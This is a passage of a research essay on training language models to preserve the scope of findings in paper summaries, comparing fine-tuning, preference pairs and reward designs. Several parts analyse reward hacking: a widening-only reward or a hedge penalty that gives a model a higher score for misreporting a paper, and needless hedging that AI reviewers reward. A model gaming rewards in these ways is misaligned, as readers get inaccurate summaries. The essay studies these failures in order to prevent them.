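Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers and found that its retractions mostly corrected real overstatements, but that most of the added qualifications were unnecessary for a careful reader. AI reviewers nevertheless gave higher scores to versions that addressed reviewers' likely concerns, and those scores fell when the researchers removed only the qualifications. Human readers in a small study found the same versions harder to read. The paper doesn't establish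 how GPT-6 Astra acquired the habit of adding qualifications, but a developer who used AI reviewers like these as a reward would train a model to do it.

### Example summaries and preference pairs

The simplest remedy is to fine-tune a model on good examples. Experts would record the scope of each finding in a set of papers. They would then write summaries that keep every limit that affects that scope, and the developer would train the model to reproduce these summaries.

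Such examples are expensive, and they never show the model what a bad summary looks like. Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other tasks. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a study of image captioning, fine-tuning a model on long captions lowered its average score on general questions about images from 66.9 to 58.2.

Preference pairs can show a model the difference between keeping a claim's limits and dropping them. One summary might say that dulaglutide improved blood sugar control more than placebo over 26 weeks, while the other is identical except that it omits "over 26 weeks". In direct preference optimization, the developer trains the model to make the first summary more probable relative to the second, without using a separate reward model.

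The better version in such pairs is always longer, which can teach a reward model to favor hedging in general. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a set of training pairs in which the preferred answers were longer and contained more hedges. After the reward model was trained on them, the correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging between the two answers rose from 0.07 to 0.26. A developer would therefore need about as many pairs in which the longer version is wrong because it adds a limit or hedge that the paper doesn't support.

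Bharadwaj and colleagues tried something similar on reward models. They added training pairs in which GPT-4o had rewritten the rejected answer to be vaguer. The models' disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, and their scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The paired answers also differed in more than vagueness, because people had already rejected the answers that GPT-4o rewrote. Pairs that differ only in a single limit would teach that distinction more clearly.

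*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) shows how to make preference pairs without human labels. A detector finds unsupported content in a draft, a model revises the draft, and the revision becomes the preferred version. The same procedure could work for scope if the detector also checked each claim's limits against the source.

### Rewards that count errors in both directions

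In reinforcement learning, the model writes several summaries of the same paper, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The judge's rubric could start from *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), which divides a claim into a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary of applicability and a status such as "possible" or "demonstrated". However, the paper's rule for adjusting a claim allows only an equal or weaker version, so a reward based on it would never correct a summary that was too narrow.

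Suppose two rewards score summaries of the dulaglutide abstract's conclusion. Both start at 1 and lose 0.2 for each limit that a summary widens. The second also loses 0.2 for each needless restriction or hedge.

| Summary | Widened | Too narrow or too hedged | Widening-only reward | Two-sided reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the doses, placebo, 26 weeks and "youths" | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drops the doses, placebo and 26 weeks | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
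| Keeps them all, but says the drug "might possibly" have worked, and only in these 154 patients | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

With the widening-only reward, the third summary ties with the accurate first one, and in practice it could score higher. A model that tries to write the first summary but drops one limit in a tenth of its attempts would average 0.98. The hedged third summary is safer because a sentence confined to what happened to 154 patients doesn't become broader if it loses a detail.

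The two-sided reward breaks the tie, but a summary can still score well by leaving out the main finding. "The trial studied dulaglutide" neither widens nor narrows the claim, so it would score 1 on both. The reward therefore also has to subtract points for this omission.

The quality of any such reward depends on its judge. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), which used an automatic score to train a summarizer, warns that if the scorer misses some aspects of quality, the model may overfit to those the scorer does capture. The overstatement scores from James and colleagues and the smoothing scores from *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* would both have this problem if used as rewards, since neither penalizes understatement.

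General-purpose models may not be the best judges either. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several models whether summaries were attributable to their source articles. The best model's answers correlated at 0.50 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for an older metric trained for the task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, more often than human raters did (73%), so a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes.

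Another option is to reward models for what readers learn from their summaries. In 2024, Band and colleagues trained models to write text that helps readers make well-calibrated predictions, which they called linguistic calibration. A similar method could train models to preserve a claim's scope. A simulated reader would see only the summary and estimate the probability, p, that a statement about the study is true. The reward would be 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

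Suppose the statement is that the dulaglutide trial included eight-year-olds. If the summary omits the age range, a reader might answer 50%, for a reward of 0.75. If it says "aged 10 to 17", the answer should be close to zero and the reward close to 1. The method also penalizes needless narrowing. If a summary wrongly says that every patient took metformin, a reader might give only a 10% chance that the trial included patients not taking it, and the reward would be 0.19.

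The simulated reader has to interpret text as people do, and it is doubtful that it would, because ChatGPT-5 chose generics much more often than people did. Hedges also have to be in the right places to help. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI system's wrong statements, but only 34% when the researchers hedged exactly those statements. When the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct statements, and acceptance did not change significantly.

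### A penalty for hedging in image captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* tries to discourage image-captioning models from both making up details and leaving them out. A judge model compares a new caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, and checks each one against the image. It labels false claims and missing details separately, and the reward gives more weight to serious errors.

Simpler rewards, in which the judge gave each caption a single score out of 10, reduced false claims partly because captions became shorter and left out more facts. The itemized reward still involved this trade-off, but the researchers could adjust it by changing the error weights. Captions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts when all errors had equal weight, and 1.32 false claims and 0.92 missing facts with the strongest weighting of serious errors.

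The researchers expected the model to try vague phrases such as "possibly" or "red or orange", so they added a penalty. Each caption can include one hedge per 90 words without penalty. Every further hedge multiplies the reward by e^−0.1 (about 0.905), so five extra hedges reduce it to about 61% of its original value. Hedges made up 1.75% of the words in captions without the penalty and 0.89% with it. False claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80, so the penalty mostly affected the wording.

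This is reasonable for pictures, where the colour of a car is usually plain to see. In research, the uncertainty is often part of the finding. The penalty relies on a fixed list of phrases that includes "may", "appears" and "approximately", and it doesn't check whether a hedge is justified. (The judge's separate instructions do allow hedges when an image is unclear.)

Suppose a paper reports that a drug may reduce strokes by approximately 10% and that the effect appears smaller in older patients. A faithful 60-word summary needs all three hedges, but every hedge is penalized at that length, so a reward of 1 falls to 0.74. If the model deletes all three, the two-sided reward above subtracts 0.2 for the raised certainty, which leaves 0.80. The model would therefore get a higher reward for misreporting the paper. The penalty for raised certainty also wouldn't discourage the model from leaving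 out the population or dose, since those aren't hedges.

A safer version would penalize only hedges that the source doesn't support. This seems feasible, since Liao and colleagues' automatic coder flagged 97% of the unsupported qualifications they planted in test texts and wrongly flagged 6% of the planted claims and legitimate limitations.

### Matching wording to a model's confidence

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, adjust an answer's hedges after a model has written it. Their system first estimates how confident the answer should sound, then corrects that estimate using past answers that it knows to be right or wrong. The correction is

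`μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b)`

where μ is the original confidence, logit(μ) is the logarithm of its odds, σ turns the result back into a probability, and the system learns w and b from the past answers. If w is 0.5 and b is 0, for example, 90% confidence becomes 75%. The system then looks up phrases that convey about that much confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with them.

Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models and three sets of questions. The best starting estimate came from sampling 20 answers to each question and measuring how many agreed in meaning. With it, the gap between expressed confidence and accuracy shrank by 45% to 59% across the question sets. A second measure, how much readers would have to change their minds on learning the truth, fell by 22% to 66%. Three language models served as the readers, although the researchers also checked them against human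 ratings.

Training a model to express its own confidence is different from training it to match a source. Suppose a paper says that a drug "may" prevent strokes, and the model is 95% sure that it does because it has learned about later trials. Calibration to the model's own confidence would remove the "may" and misreport the paper. It could also add doubt to an obscure result that a paper states firmly. Such calibration can be useful when a user asks whether a drug works, but a summary of one paper should keep the paper's level of certainty. In either case, changing the hedges does not change the scope of the claim.

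### An experiment that would settle the matter

No published experiment appears to train a model specifically to preserve scope in research summaries, though such work could exist under another name. A good experiment would give copies of a single model the same papers but a different kind of training each: example summaries, balanced preference pairs, a widening-only reward or a two-sided reward. An untrained copy would get careful instructions and the full papers, as a baseline that training must beat to be worthwhile. That combination already removed more than half of the materially smoothed claims in the audit of research agents.

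Each copy would summarize papers from fields absent from the training, and people who don't know which copy wrote a summary would label each limit as kept, widened or narrowed. If the copy without the training widens 30% of findings and the copy with it widens 20%, the researchers would need about 290 summaries from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also keep the summaries the same length, so that a copy can't score better just by writing more.

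The same experiment could test the proposed causes. The researchers would score the original model before and after its training on human feedback, using summaries of two or three fixed lengths. If the model kept claims' limits before the feedback and dropped them afterwards at the same length, the feedback would be the cause. If it dropped them only in the shortest summaries, brevity would be the better explanation. If it dropped them at every stage and length, that would suggest the training text was the cause.
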